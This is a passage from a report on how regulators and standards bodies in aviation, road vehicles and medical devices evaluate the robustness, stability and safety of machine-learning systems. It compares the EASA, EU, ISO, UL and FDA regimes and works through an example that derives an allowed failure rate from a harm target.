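EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. They tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024), compared three kinds of method:

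| What engineers want to check | Field trials and expert review | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable, probably too large |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistics |
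| Which inputs the network relies on | Expert judgement | Not suitable | Suitable alongside expert review |
| Which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large networks | Needs human effort | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

They conclude that engineers can verify most stability and robustness properties only locally, except for some networks with few inputs. They therefore recommend combining methods, and suggest using field trials and expert review on their own only for low-criticality applications.

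MLEAP also concluded that EASA's stability and robustness requirements are workable. That seems right for networks like those in ACAS Xu, which have five inputs. But LM-12 requires stability across the whole ODD, and proofs for a camera network cover only small regions, so most of the evidence has to come from sampling.

The evidence on generalisation, a network's ability to maintain its performance on new data, was weaker. Under objective LM-14, applicants should verify their generalisation bounds, which are calculated limits on how much worse a network will perform on new data than on the data used to build it. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Galibert and colleagues also warn that a figure such as 95% accuracy means little until engineers know how the 5% of errors are distributed. SMIRK's results support this, because its average concealed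 its failures to detect the road worker.

### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 2 covered systems that assist people or work with them. The new issue adds "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent. It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge.

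*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters, describes another change that could affect how much testing a network needs. If an applicant showed that an AI system made operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, except where a failure could be catastrophic. If this idea stays in the final text, the evidence for the overall benefit will need as much scrutiny as the evidence for the network, because it would justify requiring less evidence for the network.

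The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, the work builds on Issue 2, so the objectives above are the best available guide to what the rules will require. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion for how much assurance they need.

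Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on EASA's first proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal binds applicants until both are final.

The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025 and later gave a date of 30 June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes it as still a draft in October 2026.

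The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised networks that do not learn in service and, in aircraft, only development assurance level C or below (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The standard therefore does not yet cover functions that require the failure rates Littlewood and Strigini argued nobody could demonstrate. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

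The FAA is also still developing its approach. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are adapting existing certification principles to machine learning instead of replacing them. Applicants must still meet the ordinary requirements for aircraft systems, which include tracing each function to a requirement and testing it. Where developers can't trace a trained weight to a requirement, an ODD can partly fill the gap, as Collins Aerospace's altitude network showed.

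### Road vehicles

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 is binding on manufacturers who seek approval for fully automated vehicles. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety processes, assess the credibility of its simulations, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. The regulation includes an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

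The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes guidance on applying EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers safety targets and ways of demonstrating "safety as a threshold". *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) added guidance on approval tests and operational design domains.

Several voluntary standards deal more directly with testing under varying conditions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to make out a pedestrian against low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, the standard's term for a circumstance that sets off such a hazard. Engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and designed stress tests suit this task. They also look for evidence that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough, for which adaptive stress testing and long road trials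 are better suited.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) lists among emerging standards, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, verify that the AI meets them, and use the evidence to argue that it is safe. The technical specification ISO/TS 5083, *Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, verification and validation of the whole driving system.

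UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics and hazards that the case must address, including operating conditions, but sets no pass mark for any test. An independent assessor judges whether the argument is adequate. Neither UL 4600 nor these three ISO documents prescribe one set of combined conditions for every vehicle.

### Medical devices

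The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for each device against its intended use. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers test on data that is independent of the development data and representative of the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals. Like all FDA guidance, it does not bind manufacturers.

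Independent data and subgroup results would expose many, but not all, of the failures in the skin-lesion and X-ray studies. A model that answers from the wording of a question could score well in every subgroup. Lotfinia and colleagues' image swaps would reveal this, so manufacturers have good reason to include such tests even if a reviewer does not ask for them.

The FDA has separate final guidance, first issued in December 2024, on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes, such as retraining on images from new scanners, and the tests and acceptance criteria the changed version must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Agreeing the criteria in advance stops a manufacturer from choosing an easier limit after seeing the results, but the manufacturer should still record how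 many retrained versions failed before one passed.

### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in itself or its environment. The article doesn't define "appropriate" or specify a test. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider could hardly provide this information without some kind of stress test.

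These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for aircraft and cars, but it does not apply Article 15 to them directly. Article 108 sets out the Commission's duty for aviation and led to NPA 2025-07.

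The ISO/IEC 24029 series offers methods that could give a term like "robustness" a specific meaning, but it is voluntary. ISO published the first part, an overview, in 2021, and the second, on formal methods, in 2023. The third, on statistical methods, became a Draft International Standard in 2025.

Galibert and colleagues point out that EASA uses "stability" for ordinary variation in the inputs and "robustness" for adverse conditions, while ISO/IEC tends to call both "robustness". A report of good robustness under the ISO/IEC definition might therefore be based only on tests with mild sensor noise, which would not satisfy EASA's LM-13.

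### The regimes compared

| Regime | Force in October 2026 | Who sets the thresholds | Evidence accepted | Combined conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Applicant, subject to EASA's review | Tests, with formal methods where practical | All pairs of ODD parameters |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Manufacturer, with an indicative death rate | Audit, simulation, track and road tests | Through traffic scenarios |
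| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Developer | Analysis, simulation and road tests | Through scenarios, with no fixed set |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Developer, subject to independent assessment | Any that the safety case can justify | No fixed set |
| FDA guidance | Guidance | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Mainly statistical and clinical tests | No fixed set |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties postponed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
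| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Developer | Formal proof | Depends on the stated input set |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Tester, before the assessment | Statistical tests | Meaningful combinations |

NPA 2025-07 and ED-324 do not appear in the table because neither is final.

### Fixed numbers or a case for each system?

The regimes differ on who should decide what is safe enough. One side favours fixed numerical thresholds, which make products comparable and are hard for a developer to adjust in its own favour. A developer that sets its own limit may be tempted to choose one its network already meets. SMIRK's 93% detection requirement was borrowed, which shows how loosely a team can set a limit even when it is open about the process.

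The other side prefers a separate argument for each system, as in UL 4600. A network's tolerable error depends on the vehicle, so one limit cannot suit every design. A constant 1 m error in a position estimate might be harmless on a wide runway but not on a narrow taxiway. Fixed tests may also encourage manufacturers to design for them, as Kidd and Spivey warned about standard mannequins.

Tan's study of AI in structural engineering illustrates a compromise between fixed criteria and engineering judgement, although it concerns the design process and not a network in a vehicle. Tan set the acceptance criteria before analysing part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses were favourable, but the evidence that the calculation had converged did not meet its criterion, so the result did not count as a pass and the decision went to an engineer. Setting the criteria in advance made the missing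 evidence harder to overlook, and the engineer could still take the circumstances into account.

For safety-critical networks, it makes most sense to set a limit on harm and derive the network's allowed failure rate from it. The EU's indicative target, for example, is one death in 10 million hours. The other figures in this example are invented, and it assumes for simplicity that every failure to brake for a crossing pedestrian is fatal. If a car meets such a pedestrian once every 10 hours, it may fail to brake on at most one encounter in a million. If an independent backup catches 99% of the detector's misses, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 10,000. In a city where the car meets a pedestrian every hour, the detector may miss one in 100,000 with the same backup.

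Regulators could then compare vehicles by the same level of harm. Each developer would have to justify the encounter rate and the 99% figure for the backup. Those justifications need as much checking as the detector, particularly the assumption that the backup and the detector fail independently. Direct testing cannot easily replace the derivation, because by the 3/n rule, supporting the overall target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars.
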